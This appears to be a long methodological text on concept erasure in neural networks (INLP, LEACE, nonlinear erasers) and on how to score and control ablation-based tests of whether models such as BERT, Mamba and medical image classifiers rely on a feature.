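The best-known use of these methods to test reliance is *amnesic probing*, which Elazar and colleagues introduced in 2021 to find out which grammatical information BERT uses when it predicts words. They used INLP to remove one property from BERT's representation of each word in a sentence, then passed the result to the layer that predicts the word. In the main experiment, the word was visible in the sentence, so BERT predicted it correctly 94% of the time before any removal.

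As a control, they removed the same number of random directions and compared the drops in accuracy, since deleting hundreds of directions could damage any model. INLP might also remove other information correlated with the property, so in a second control they gave the model the property's correct value as extra input after the deletion and retrained the later layers. If accuracy recovered, the loss of the property was enough to explain the damage.

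| Property | Directions removed | Probe accuracy before removal (%) | Word accuracy after removal (%) | Word accuracy after random removal (%) | Word accuracy with the property restored (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 738 | 76.0 | 7.1 | 12.3 | 73.8 |
| Part of speech, 45 types | 585 | 89.5 | 12.3 | 56.5 | 92.7 |
| Part of speech, 12 types | 264 | 92.3 | 61.9 | 89.7 | 97.3 |
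| Type of named entity | 133 | 93.5 | 83.1 | 92.6 | 96.1 |
| Start of a phrase | 36 | 85.1 | 94.2 | 93.8 | 97.0 |
| End of a phrase | 22 | 83.1 | 94.3 | 93.9 | 96.9 |

Probes could recover the start of a phrase 85% of the time, but removing this information did not hurt task performance. Across the six properties, the rank correlation between probe accuracy and importance for the task was only about 0.09. These results are the basis for concluding that probe accuracy is a poor guide to whether the model uses a property.

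The phrase results support that conclusion well, but the correlation adds little because six properties are too few to reveal anything but a very strong relationship. The drops in accuracy also rank in exactly the same order as the number of directions removed, from 738 down to 22, so the ranking of importance may partly be a ranking of how much INLP deleted. The first row is the least informative because BERT's representations contain only 768 numbers, and removing even 738 random directions leaves the model with almost no information.

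Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025), in *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, repeated the experiment for the first three properties. Besides INLP, they tried LEACE and *mean projection*, which projects out the difference between each group's average and the average of the rest. The table shows word accuracy in percent. The figures in brackets show accuracy after removing an equal number of random directions. The intact model scored 94.1%.

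| Property | INLP | Mean projection | LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 8.7 (4.7) | 79.5 (94.0) | 86.8 (93.7) |
| Part of speech, 45 types | 14.6 (4.9) | 65.4 (93.9) | 71.0 (94.0) |
| Part of speech, 12 types | 73.0 (90.2) | 86.9 (94.1) | 90.2 (94.0) |

With INLP, random removal reduced accuracy more than targeted removal for two of the three properties, so those drops are not evidence for or against BERT using those properties. For grammatical relations, INLP removed 779 directions. Removing 779 random directions from a 768-dimensional space removes everything, so the 4.7% is the model's accuracy with no information.

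Mean projection and LEACE removed at most 45 directions. Removing that many random directions has little effect, so the drops from targeted removal stand out. These drops are far smaller than in 2021. The drop attributed to losing grammatical relations shrinks from 87 points to between 7 and 15, and the finer set of parts of speech becomes the most important property.

Dobrzeniecka and colleagues measured the side damage by comparing each representation before and after the removal. For grammatical relations, the average cosine similarity was 0.31 with INLP. Across all three properties, it was at least 0.80 with mean projection and 0.89 with LEACE. When they gave the property back to the model, accuracy returned to about 97% with mean projection or LEACE, but only to 87% with INLP.

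The researchers recommend starting with mean projection because it is simpler. But it lowered accuracy on grammatical relations by 15 points, while LEACE lowered it by 7, although both methods aim to equalise the same group averages. Much of the difference therefore probably comes from mean projection damaging other information, which makes LEACE the safer choice for estimating reliance. These figures come from single runs, although the researchers say other runs gave similar results.

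The choice of removal method can also change which layer seems to matter most. When Belrose and colleagues removed part-of-speech information from one layer of BERT at a time, the damage peaked at layer 6 with INLP and at layer 11 with LEACE.

Because LEACE removes so little, it can also be applied at every layer of a network. The erasers are fitted in order, each on representations from a network whose earlier layers have already been erased, since an eraser fitted to the intact network might miss information in the altered one. In the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA language model, removing part-of-speech information this way raised the prediction loss from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte of text, while random removal left it at 0.69. An older method that doesn't adjust for correlations between activations raised it to 3.24.

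But even LEACE raised the loss of three of the four models in another family, Pythia, above 2.66 bits, the loss of a model that uses only word frequencies. Removing grammatical categories alone shouldn't make a model worse than that, so some of the increase probably came from later layers malfunctioning on inputs unlike those they were trained on.

### New data and nonlinear classifiers

LEACE's guarantee applies to the data used to fit it. To test it on new data, Naowarat and colleagues fitted the eraser on one set of recordings, trained the probe on a second and scored the probe on a third. They tried to erase the speaker's identity from HuBERT, a network that processes speech. The eraser and the probe each used recordings of 40 different speakers. The probe named the right speaker 79.9% of the time before erasure and 54.4% after. When the researchers fitted the eraser and trained the probe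 on the same data, accuracy fell to 2.7%, which is chance.

Fitting the eraser on 1,172 speakers and removing 500 directions reduced accuracy on new speakers to 6.9%, but raised the error rate for recognising speech sounds from 12.2% to 17.1%. Speaker identity is an unusually hard case because each new speaker is a new category, while age groups and sexes stay the same. Even so, after LEACE was used to remove gender from a version of BERT trained further to predict professions, a probe could still predict gender on new data with 68.5% accuracy, 15 points above the majority guess.

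Two groups can also have the same average overall but different averages within each label. Suppose an activation is 1 for old patients with glaucoma and young healthy patients, and −1 for young patients with glaucoma and old healthy patients. If the four groups are equally large, old and young patients both average 0, so LEACE changes nothing. But among patients with the same diagnosis, the age group can be read perfectly from this activation. *Operational Abstractions of Neural Network Concepts via Topological Representations* (2026) found that in real representations, too, a feature that linear probes can barely recover overall may be easier to recover within each label.

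A linear readout applied directly to the erased representation has the same average score in every group. But the network's later layers are nonlinear and can use group differences that don't affect the averages. Suppose x and y have mean 0 and variance 1 in both age groups, but their correlation is 0.8 in old patients and −0.8 in young ones. The product xy then averages 0.8 in old patients and −0.8 in young ones, and a network can approximate this product. In an image model studied in *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026), nonlinear probes could still recover an image's background after LEACE with an AUC above 0.98, and linear probes could recover it again within two layers.

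To block nonlinear classifiers too, a method has to make the groups' entire distributions match. *Nonlinear Concept Erasure* (Saillenfest and Lemberger, 2025) applies a version of LEACE, then searches for a further projection that makes the distributions as similar as possible. On the BERT biographies, keeping 50 dimensions reduced a nonlinear probe's accuracy on gender from 99.4% to 54.1%, within a point of always guessing the majority gender, but accuracy on profession also fell, from 80.0% to 54.1%. With 150 dimensions, accuracy was 55.9% on gender and 65.5% on profession.

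In *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure*, Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti (2026) tested earlier methods against a wider range of nonlinear classifiers. On three text datasets, classifiers could still predict the feature with accuracy 8 to 14 points above chance after the best of those methods was applied. Their own method, Obliviator, repeatedly trains a small network to reduce the statistical dependence between the representation and the feature. It brought accuracy close to chance on all three datasets.

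Accuracy fell much more when the removed feature was closely linked to the label. The researchers removed information about race, inferred from dialect, from representations of tweets, and then predicted whether each tweet was happy or sad. When each dialect was equally common among happy and sad tweets, removal that lowered accuracy on race to 55% also lowered accuracy on sentiment from 75.4% to 74.5%. When 80% of the happy tweets and 20% of the sad ones were in African-American English, accuracy on sentiment fell from 72.4% to 57.8%.

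Obliviator did less damage to representations from newer language models, especially when it could use the labels to determine what to preserve. Using the labels is risky in a test of reliance, because the eraser then learns to make them easier to predict, and some of the remaining accuracy may come from the eraser rather than the original representations.

Belrose and colleagues conjectured that blocking every nonlinear classifier without destroying other information is infeasible unless researchers know in detail how the data arose. The newest method gets a guarantee by making assumptions about this. In *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering*, Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham (2026) train one network to compress each representation and another to rebuild it from the compressed version and the feature's value, with a penalty that pushes the compressed version to be independent of the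 feature. They prove that if the rebuilding is perfect and this independence is complete, the compressed version contains everything in the representation except the feature.

The proof assumes that everything else in the representation is independent of the feature, which is false for age and signs of glaucoma. Training may also not reach the ideal solution. On the BERT biographies, Simai and colleagues nevertheless report higher accuracy on profession with their method than with Obliviator at the same level of erasure, even though their method never uses the profession labels.

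Nonlinear erasers can also be awkward to use in an ablation. Obliviator's output can have a different number of dimensions from the original representation. *MANCE* (2026) notes that researchers can train probes on an output of a different size, but can't put it back into the network as it is. They therefore can't use a fixed readout. Saillenfest and Lemberger's projection avoids this problem because it can keep the original number of dimensions. With Simai and colleagues' method, researchers could rebuild every representation with the same value of the feature and pass the results to the original readout.

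## Scoring the drop in AUC

The AUC drop used so far is a raw difference, the AUC before the ablation (the *clean* AUC) minus the AUC after it. Raw drops are hard to compare across classifiers that start at different heights above chance. A classifier that falls from 0.95 to 0.89 keeps most of its ability to rank patients. One that falls from 0.62 to 0.56 loses half of it, yet the raw drop is 0.06 both times. The *chance-normalised drop* divides by the distance the AUC had to fall:

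normalised drop = (clean AUC − ablated AUC) / (clean AUC − chance)

With chance at 0.5, the first classifier's normalised drop is 0.06 / 0.45 = 13% and the second's is 0.06 / 0.12 = 50%. For the six eyes in the opening example, whose AUC fell from 0.89 to 0.67, it is 57%. Medical statisticians get the same effect from the Gini index, 2 × AUC − 1, which is zero at chance. The normalised drop is the share of the Gini index that the ablation removes.

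The normalised drop is unreliable for weak classifiers. If the clean AUC is 0.52, a drop of 0.01 counts as half of the classifier's performance above chance, but could easily be noise. The normalised drop can also exceed 100% if the ablated classifier ranks cases worse than chance, or be negative if the ablation improves the AUC.

Chance isn't always 0.5, either. Noël (2026), in *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, examined directions meant to show whether a language model recognises a prompt as a test. The usual score takes the layer whose AUC is furthest above or below 0.5, and with 24 to 36 layers, one will be some distance from 0.5 by luck. The standard test set also compares artificial multiple-choice questions with real user requests, which look different. For both reasons, directions that Noël built to carry no information about testing still reproduced much of the published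 scores. If such directions reach 0.6 and an ablation takes a real probe from 0.8 to 0.65, the normalised drop is 50% with chance set at 0.5 and 75% with chance set at 0.6. The second figure better describes what the probe lost.

### When accuracy falls and the ranking stays

Suppose a classifier gives two patients with glaucoma scores of 3 and 4 and two healthy patients scores of 1 and 2, and the clinic's threshold is 2.5. Accuracy and AUC are both 1. An ablation then subtracts 2 from every score, so the glaucoma patients score 1 and 2, the healthy ones score −1 and 0, and nobody reaches the threshold. Accuracy falls to one half, but the AUC stays at 1 because every glaucoma patient still scores higher than every healthy one.

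Zero ablation can easily cause such a shift. If the deleted component added about 2 points to every score, setting it to zero removes those points, while setting it to its mean leaves the average score unchanged. Changing the threshold easily corrects for the shift. When the AUC is 1, the lowest positive score is above the highest negative one, so any threshold between them classifies every case correctly, as *Learning twin primality from pairs of modular-inverse graphs* (2026) proves. In this example, any threshold between 0 and 1 works.

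A clinic that wants to know whether its system would still work without a feature needs the accuracy at the threshold it uses. But the AUC is usually a more informative measure of how much a classifier relies on the feature. Researchers who also want an accuracy can choose a new threshold on separate data after the ablation.

### Measuring separation with d'

The AUC has a ceiling at 1, and close to the ceiling even large differences between classifiers look small. To see how much this matters we need a measure of separation without a ceiling. The standard choice is *d'* ("d-prime"), which Das and Geisler (2020), in *Methods to integrate multinormals and compute classification measures*, define for two Gaussian groups with the same spread as the distance between their averages divided by that spread:

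d' = |μ₁ − μ₀| / s

If glaucoma patients score 7 on average, healthy ones score 5, and the standard deviation within each group is 1, then d' = 2. The formula for two Gaussian groups in the previous section becomes

AUC = Φ(d' / √2)

with Φ defined as before. The groups needn't have exactly the same spread. The proof in *Comparing Linear Probes with Mahalanobis Cosine Similarity* (2026) uses only the sum of the two variances, so we can take s² to be their average.

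| d' | 0 | 0.3 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.5 | 0.584 | 0.760 | 0.921 | 0.983 | 0.998 |

Going from a d' of 0 to 1 adds 0.26 to the AUC, and going from 3 to 4 adds 0.015.

Das and Geisler also give the d' of the best classifier that uses two features. If the features separate the groups by d₁ and d₂ on their own, and ρ is the correlation between them within each group, then

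d'² = (d₁² + d₂² − 2ρd₁d₂) / (1 − ρ²)

We can use this to work out what deleting one feature does in three cases. In each case, every feature has a d' of 2 on its own.

If the classifier has only one feature, deleting it takes the AUC from 0.921 to 0.5.

If the classifier uses two independent features, each with d' = 2, their correlation ρ is zero and their squared d' values add, giving d'² = 4 + 4 = 8. The combined d' is then 2.83, and the clean AUC is Φ(2) = 0.977. Deleting either feature lowers the AUC to 0.921.

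If the two features are identical copies, the second adds nothing, so deleting one leaves the AUC at 0.921. (The formula becomes 0/0 at ρ = 1, but when both features have d' = 2 it simplifies to d'² = 8 / (1 + ρ), which approaches 4 as ρ approaches 1.)

| What the classifier uses | Clean AUC | AUC after deleting one feature | Raw drop | Normalised drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| one feature | 0.921 | 0.5 | 0.421 | 100% |
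| two independent features | 0.977 | 0.921 | 0.056 | 12% |
| two identical copies | 0.921 | 0.921 | 0 | 0% |

The deleted feature is equally informative in all three rows, and in the last row the readout may well have given it half of the total weight. A small drop therefore means that the classifier can do nearly as well with the remaining features, not necessarily that the deleted feature contributed little.

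Features that partly overlap give results in between. At a correlation of 0.5, the clean AUC is 0.949 and the drop is 0.027. Two copies of a feature are identical only if their noise is also the same. If a network stores age twice with separate errors in each copy, the copies behave more like the independent features, because averaging them cancels some of the error.

The small drops in the second and third rows have different causes. In the second row, the drop is small because the AUC is close to its maximum of 1. For example, if the other features give a d' of 4, adding our independent feature raises d' to √20 = 4.47, and deleting it lowers the AUC by less than 0.002. Measured in d'², the loss is 4 in this example and in the first two rows. Researchers can convert an AUC to d' with d' = √2 × Φ⁻¹(AUC), then square it. In the third row, the features are identical copies, so deleting one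 causes no loss on any scale. Researchers have to remove both copies to reveal their contribution.

Medical statisticians see the same ceiling when they add a new blood test or risk factor to an existing model. Enserro and Miller (2025), in *Improving the Estimation of Prediction Increment Measures in Logistic and Survival Analysis*, note that a predictor can be statistically significant and still barely raise the AUC, especially if the AUC was already high. In an example from *Alternative Performance Measures for Prediction Models*, a marker that is independent of the existing score raises the AUC from 0.822 to 0.841. If the scores are roughly Gaussian, the formula implies that this marker would have an AUC of about 0.65 by itself, much higher than one would expect from a gain of 0.019.

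Real scores are often skewed or bunched together, and then the conversion between AUC and d' can be wrong. An AUC of 1 also gives an infinite d'. *Automated Perceptually-Motivated Assessment of Photographic Consistency in Paired Clinical Photographs* (2026) therefore reports both the AUC counted directly from the scores and the AUC calculated from d'. This is sensible because if the two disagree, the Gaussian formula doesn't fit.

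### What an average can hide

Zeroing single units in Deepshik Sharma's aircraft classifier changed no predictions, but one finer measure did move. Zeroing a unit everywhere in the image lowered the probability of the correct aircraft by less than 0.001 on average, while the *margin*, which is the correct aircraft's score minus the highest score of any other aircraft, fell by 0.113, compared with 0.001 for a randomly chosen unit. The fall was largest, at 0.352, for a unit that responds to the wings and engines of the Boeing 747. (These falls are relative to images that went through the autoencoder with every unit intact, because the autoencoder's reconstruction alters the activations slightly.)

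The effect is hard to see in probabilities because they flatten out near 1. If only two aircraft are in contention, the probability of the correct one is 1 / (1 + e^(−margin)). Lowering a margin of 8 by 0.113 changes the probability from 0.99966 to 0.99962, while lowering a margin of 0.05 by the same amount changes the prediction. The AUC flattens out too. If every Boeing 747 already scores well above every other aircraft, lowering the 747s' scores by 0.35 reverses few pairs or none. The margins show that the classifier uses these units, but only a little, since blurring the image around the place where a unit was most active lowered the margin by 4.9.

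Gains and losses can also cancel, which hides an effect. In *H-Probes*, Dawes, Sharma and colleagues (2026) looked for the directions in which language models represent positions in a tree, such as an item's depth and its distance from another item. In one experiment, they projected these directions out of a 14-billion-parameter reasoning model while it answered questions from HiBench, a benchmark of reasoning about hierarchies. On 82 questions about the common ancestor of items in a tree, the model's accuracy was 40.24% both before and after the ablation.

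But they weren't the same correct answers. The percentages that the researchers report correspond to these counts:

| | Right before, still right | Wrong before, now right | Total right |
|---|---|---|---|
| No ablation | 33 of 33 | 0 of 49 | 33 |
| Tree directions removed | 17 of 33 | 16 of 49 | 33 |
| Random directions removed | 24 of 33 | 11 of 49 | 35 |

Removing the tree directions changed the result on nearly two in five questions, but the number of right answers stayed the same because 16 answers went from right to wrong and 16 from wrong to right.

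It is less clear how much of this is specific to the tree directions. Removing random directions also changed 20 answers. The model writes out its reasoning before it answers, so almost any early disturbance can change the result. Removing the tree directions lost seven more correct answers than removing random ones, which is suggestive, but 33 questions are a thin basis for a conclusion. Dawes and colleagues call their results outside the main task exploratory. The unchanged total is also imprecise. With 16 changes each way among 82 questions, a 95% interval for the change in accuracy runs from about −14 to +14 points.

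The same table shows the danger of testing an ablation only on cases that the model originally got right, as Dawes and colleagues did in their main experiments. Accuracy on those cases can only fall. Removing random directions raised accuracy over all 82 questions by two points, but it would count as a loss of 27 points if scored only on the cases the model originally got right.

Gains and losses can cancel in an AUC as well. An ablation that corrects the order of 50 pairs and reverses 50 correctly ordered pairs leaves the AUC unchanged. Counting the pairs that changed order in each direction takes little work, as does reporting the drop separately for groups such as older and younger patients.

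### Comparing the drop with irrelevant deletions

A 0.03 drop in AUC means little until we know how much AUC would drop after an irrelevant deletion of the same kind. Researchers use several controls to measure this, and these are useful for detecting different errors.

The most common, which Elazar and colleagues used in amnesic probing, is to remove a *random subspace of equal dimension*. It catches damage that comes from deleting that many directions of any kind. On a set of school mathematics problems, Dawes and colleagues found that removing the subspace for distances between reasoning steps cost a chat model 33.8 points, compared with 6.2 points for a random subspace of the same dimension. (They tested only problems that the model had solved, so both numbers are inflated, but the comparison is still fair.)

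This control is often too weak. In a representation with 1,024 activations, two random directions contain on average 0.2% of the variance, and deleting them has almost no effect. Sharma found that it lowered the retinal models' AUC by less than 0.001 on the larger of two datasets. A feature's subspace usually contains much more variance than that, so removing it could do more damage simply because it is a bigger change, as Khan and colleagues found with their emotion subspace.

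We can catch this error by using *random directions of equal variance* as a control, which we build by mixing principal components. Suppose the representations have a variance of 9 along the age direction, and variances of 25 and 1 along two principal components. A direction with weights √(1/3) and √(2/3) on those two components has a variance of 25/3 + 2/3 = 9. By deleting many such mixtures, one at a time, we can see how much the AUC usually drops when that much variance is removed. This control can be strict, because a network may well represent the label along its high-variance directions, and deleting those would lower the AUC a lot. Dawes and colleagues used an even stricter control, the leading principal components, which contain more variance than any other subspace of the same size. In their main task of finding paths through small trees, removing the tree directions lowered accuracy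 about as much as removing the leading components of the model's reasoning text, and somewhat less than removing those of the tokens that name the tree's nodes.

A third control, *shuffled feature labels*, repeats the procedure that produced the feature's direction, which the other two do not. The researchers give each patient the age of another, randomly chosen patient, compute the difference of means between the "old" and "young" groups as before, delete that direction, and measure the drop in AUC. Any drop comes from the procedure, since the shuffled ages are unrelated to the patients.

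The shuffled direction consists of sampling noise in the two group averages. This noise is largest where the representations vary most, so the direction isn't uniformly random. If one activation has a standard deviation of 5 and another of 1, the shuffled direction will usually point mostly along the first. Shuffling therefore reproduces some of the high variance of a real feature direction without any matching, and removing the shuffled direction can lower AUC substantially. At an early layer of one chest X-ray model, Sharma measured a drop of 0.023 among patients matched on age, but shuffled ages and sexes gave an average drop of 0.024. Without the shuffles, the drop of 0.023 would have looked like an effect of the patients' characteristics.

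Repeating the shuffle many times gives a p-value:

p = (1 + number of shuffles with a drop at least as large as the real one) / (1 + number of shuffles)

Adding one to the numerator and denominator counts the real assignment of ages as one of the possible assignments, so p can never be zero. If 3 out of 100 shuffles match or exceed the real drop, p = 4/101 = 0.040. If none do, p = 1/101 = 0.0099, the smallest value that 100 shuffles can give. This minimum matters when researchers test many models or layers. With a Bonferroni correction for 12 tests, p must be at most 0.05/12 = 0.0042, which requires at least 239 shuffles.

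The shuffle must give both eyes of a patient the same new age. If the researchers remove age and sex together, they should shuffle them as a pair, as Sharma did, to preserve any association between them. A small p-value rules out only generic damage, because shuffling also breaks the links between age and everything else that the real direction may contain.

The spread of the control drops should be reported along with their average. Noël used random directions and shuffled labels as controls, and found that the two differed more in spread than in average. Suppose the real drop is 0.03 and the control drops average 0.005. The real drop is 12.5 standard deviations above that average if the controls have a standard deviation of 0.002, but only 1.25 above it if they have a standard deviation of 0.02. In the second case, a control could produce a similar drop by chance.

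### How uncertain the drop is

The controls show what a deletion would cost without the feature. A separate question is how much the drop would change with other patients. The usual answer is a *paired bootstrap*:

1. Draw patients at random with replacement, until the sample is as large as the original.
2. Compute the clean and the ablated AUC on this sample and subtract.
3. Repeat this 1,000 times or more and take the range that contains the middle 95% of the differences.

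The second step pairs the two AUCs by computing both on the same sample. A sample with many easy cases raises both, and most of that effect cancels in the subtraction. If each AUC has a standard error of 0.02 and their correlation is 0.95, the standard error of the difference is 0.02 × √(2 × 0.05) = 0.006. Treating them as independent would give 0.028, which would make most of the drops in this field undetectable. Paired intervals can still be wide, as with the retinal model whose AUC fell by 0.057 on a dataset of 210 patients, where Sharma's interval runs from 0.023 to 0.097.

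Step 1 draws patients rather than images because a person's two eyes are alike, so 200 eyes from 100 people contain less information than 200 eyes from 200 people. In the extreme case where both eyes always get the same score, resampling single eyes would make the standard error too small by a factor of 1.4. The relevant group can be larger than a patient. The study of clinical photographs resampled whole publications, 51 at a time, because images from one publication share their lighting and camera. The same grouping applies when researchers split the data for training and testing, because a classifier trained on one of a patient's eyes and tested on the other can score well by recognising the patient.

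The DeLong test uses a formula for the standard error of a difference between two AUCs and is much faster than a bootstrap. Enserro and Miller warn against it when one model is nested in the other, meaning that the larger model can do everything the smaller one can. A refitted linear readout meets this condition, because a linear classifier on the ablated representation is a special case of one on the full representation. If the deleted feature is useless, the distribution of the difference in AUC is concentrated near zero with a long right tail, so the formula's assumption of a normal distribution fails. In Enserro and Miller's simulations, the formula-based intervals were adequate only when the added predictor had a strong effect. They recommend the percentile bootstrap described above.

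Bootstrapping the test cases doesn't capture any variation that arises before the test. If training the readout, splitting the data or training the network involves random choices, researchers need to repeat the whole experiment with different *seeds* (the numbers that start the random-number generator) and report all of the results. But repeated runs on the same patients aren't independent evidence. If 18 of 20 runs show a drop, the result is stable across the random choices, but the same unusual patients could be responsible for the drop in all 18.

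How researchers obtained the direction can matter more than either. Noël built directions from 36 pairs of prompt wordings, keeping the rest of the text constant. Two directions built from the same wording but different examples were almost identical, with a cosine of 0.9995, while the cosine between directions from different wordings averaged 0.37. Resampling only the examples would therefore have made the direction seem almost perfectly precise, even though another reasonable wording would have given a very different one. In the same study, the correlation between a model's size and its score ranged from −0.82 to +0.94 across three choices of wording. Small technical choices that published descriptions don't specify, such as which tokens to average over, accounted for 27.5% of the variance in the scores. Noël tested how well the directions detect something and did no ablation, but ablation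 starts from the same kind of direction, so it makes sense to repeat it with several versions.

Last, researchers shouldn't choose the subspace on the data they use to measure the drop. Sharma computes the directions from the training patients only, then projects them out of both the training and test representations. The same rule applies to choosing the layer. Suppose the feature has no effect at any of 24 layers, and each measured drop has a standard error of 0.01. If the errors are independent, the largest of the 24 drops will be about 0.02 on average. Neighbouring layers have similar errors, so the real bias is smaller, but it always favours finding an effect. Dawes and colleagues list this as a limitation of their study, because they picked the best layer for each model without setting data aside for the choice.

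The clean solution is to split the patients into three groups, using one to find the direction, one to choose the layer and the number of directions, and one to measure the drop. With a few hundred patients, the third group may be too small. In that case, researchers can search all the layers in each shuffle as well as in the real data, and compare the largest real drop with the largest drop from each shuffle.

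## Refitting a classifier to check that the information has gone

To check that a deletion removed the feature, researchers train a new probe on the altered representations and see whether it still recovers the feature. Controls can't establish this, because they only show whether the drop in accuracy is larger than an arbitrary deletion would cause.

Jiang explains the need for this check with the example of a network that stores a feature twice. Let y be 1 or −1, let the representation be h = (y, y), and suppose the network's task is to output y. A researcher fits a probe that happens to use only the first number. Deleting the probe's direction, (1, 0), leaves (0, y).

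| Classifier | AUC before deletion | AUC after deletion |
|---|---|---|
| original probe, using the first number | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| new probe, trained after the deletion | – | 1.0 |
| network that uses the first number | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| network that uses the second number | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| network that adds the two numbers | 1.0 | 1.0 |

After the deletion, a new probe still recovers y perfectly from the second number, even though the original probe gives every case the same score. All three networks work out their answer from y, but only one gets worse. In the network that adds the two numbers, the deletion halves every score but doesn't change the ranking, so the AUC stays the same. A researcher who judged by the AUC drop alone would wrongly conclude that two of the three networks don't use y.

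The example depends on which direction the probe uses. With two identical copies, the difference of class means is (2, 2), and projecting it out removes both copies, leaving (0, 0). In real networks, the copies have different noise. A probe weights them unequally to cancel some of that noise, so deleting its direction leaves part of the feature. In the earlier Gaussian example, a new probe still reached an AUC of 0.746 after the deletion.

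### Four possible results

Performance either drops or doesn't, and a new probe either recovers the feature or fails, which gives four combinations.

| | New probe recovers the feature | New probe is at chance |
|---|---|---|
| Performance drops | The network used something in the deleted directions. The drop may understate its reliance on the feature. | The network probably relies on the feature at this point, if controls rule out other damage. |
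| Performance stays the same | The network can do without the deleted directions, but may use the feature from elsewhere. | The network doesn't need the feature in a linearly readable form at this point. |

Dobrzeniecka and colleagues added this check to amnesic probing. In their test on grammatical relations, a probe identified a word's relation about 75% of the time before this information was removed. After removal with mean projection or LEACE, a new probe was right 14% of the time, close to the 11% from always guessing the most common relation. The removal also made BERT's word predictions worse, and by more than random deletions did.

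Phrase starts are an example of the bottom-right case. Elazar and colleagues removed directions until a new probe's accuracy was within one percentage point of always guessing the more common answer, and BERT still predicted words as well as before. They suggest that BERT processes phrase boundaries in earlier layers and no longer needs them at the end. When they hid the word being predicted from BERT in a second set of experiments, removing phrase boundaries did the most damage in the middle layers, although the damage was small for phrase starts. Finding no effect at one layer therefore doesn't show that the whole network makes no use of the feature.

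Jiang argues that if a new probe recovers the feature, neither a large drop nor a small one shows whether the network needed it. This is correct if "needed" means that the network couldn't do the task without some form of the feature. But the network that uses only the first number does rely on y, and the deletion detects this. So when the feature survives, a small drop is much harder to interpret than a large one.

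### Deleting directions until a new probe fails

Jiang tested the problem on three tasks in which a network takes in a sequence and gives a running result after every symbol:

- In *Parity*, the network reports whether the number of ones so far is odd or even.
- In *S3*, each symbol stands for one of two ways to rearrange three objects, and the network reports the combined rearrangement, of which there are six.
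- In *Dyck-2*, the symbols are two types of brackets, and the network reports how deeply they are nested, from 0 to 10.

Jiang trained five kinds of network on each task: a transformer, Mamba, its successor Mamba-2, and two older recurrent designs, LSTM and GRU. All had four layers with 128 activations each. Each combination of task and design was trained with four seeds, giving 60 networks.

Deleting the probe's direction had almost no effect on how well a new probe could recover the feature. Probe accuracy stayed at 1.000 for the transformer on Dyck-2 and went from 0.987 to 0.988 for Mamba on Parity. It changed by at most 0.02 in 58 of the 60 networks. New probes also recovered the feature after Jiang deleted every direction the original probe used, including all ten for Dyck-2.

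The networks' own performance fell by about a third on Dyck-2 and by at most 4.9% on Parity and S3. The small drops would suggest that the networks hardly use the very quantities they report. (An appendix gives larger drops for the transformer and Mamba, including 32% and 19% on Parity, so the size of the single-direction effect is uncertain.)

Jiang then used iterative projection to delete up to 100 directions in the running network. The drops below are chance-normalised, but for accuracy instead of AUC. In nine of the ten combinations of design and task for Parity and S3, the drop was between 0.78 and 0.98, compared with at most 0.039 for random subspaces of the same size. Five of the 15 combinations show how the results varied:

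| Task and network | Directions deleted | New probe's accuracy | Chance | Drop | Drop with random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parity, Mamba-2 | 66 | 0.517 | 0.5 | 0.972 | 0.000 |
| S3, Mamba-2 | 77 | 0.184 | 0.167 | 0.981 | 0.021 |
| Parity, Mamba | 72 | 0.512 | 0.5 | 0.464 | 0.000 |
| Parity, LSTM | 100 | 0.859 | 0.5 | 0.965 | 0.000 |
| Dyck-2, transformer | 100 | 0.314 | 0.091 | 0.932 | 0.586 |

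The Mamba-2 results are the cleanest, because the accuracy of new probes fell almost to chance and deleting random directions did almost no damage. But in seven of the ten combinations for Parity and S3, at least one network reached the limit of 100 deleted directions while a new probe could still recover the feature. The LSTM on Parity lost nearly all its performance, although a new probe was still right 86% of the time. This shows that the LSTM used the deleted directions, but not how it would perform without the feature.

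The reversal is also less surprising than it looks, because the feature in these tasks is the label itself, and Jiang mostly erased it at the last layer for Parity and S3. Usually only a normalisation step and a linear readout come after that layer. A linear readout can't use information that no linear probe can find, so a complete erasure there almost has to ruin performance. The experiment is good evidence that deleting a single direction can miss a feature the network uses, but it is less informative about a feature such as age, which differs from the label.

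In one Mamba network trained on Parity, deleting 23 directions reduced a new probe's accuracy to 0.514, yet the network performed as well as before. Perhaps the nonlinear normalisation step made the parity readable again, or perhaps the probe missed a direction that the readout uses. The results for Mamba on Parity varied widely between seeds, with a standard deviation of 0.40, so a single network isn't enough for a firm conclusion.

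On Dyck-2, deleting 100 random directions out of 128 lowered performance by 0.31 to 0.64, depending on the network, which makes random deletion too weak a control at that size. Jiang therefore compares the deletions at 32 directions, where targeted deletion lowered performance by 0.83 for the transformer and by 0.56 to 0.67 for the two Mamba designs, while random deletion lowered it by less than 0.04. The LSTM and GRU lost 0.28 and 0.14 to random deletion even at this size, so the evidence for them is weaker. But deleting 32 directions is far from complete erasure, since new probes scored well above chance even after 100 directions were deleted.

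Jiang also ran the test on two pretrained language models, Pythia-160M and Mamba-130M, after training them further on the tasks. Their layers have 768 activations, and Jiang allowed up to 256 deletions. Only 4 of 16 networks reached chance within that limit. On Parity, Pythia lost 0.71 and Mamba lost 0.89, compared with 0.02 and 0.01 when random directions were deleted. On Dyck-2, Pythia lost 0.42 from random deletions alone. Jiang treats the targeted drops as lower bounds on the drop that complete erasure would cause.

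Iterative projection causes much of this difficulty. LEACE makes the group averages equal by removing one direction for Parity, five for S3 and ten for Dyck-2. Deleting the same number of random directions would probably do little damage, even on Dyck-2.

Jiang deleted one low-variance direction from the pretrained Mamba on Parity and saw almost no drop in accuracy. The repeated erasure also confirmed that this result was misleading. Jiang now disregards a single-direction result unless the direction has at least three times the variance of a random one. To avoid choosing arbitrarily among layers where probes do equally well, Jiang takes the earliest layer whose probe accuracy is within 0.5 points of the best.

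### Deleting language and finding it again

Fixed and new probes also gave very different results in *Beyond Accuracy* (Punglia, Telwadkar and colleagues, 2026), a study of multilingual language models. The researchers took 7,500 competition problems from the MATH collection, each in eleven languages, and computed the average representation for each language. They then projected out the ten directions that span the differences between these averages. To test the deletion, they used 250 school-level problems from another collection, MGSM, in the same languages, and trained probes to identify the language.

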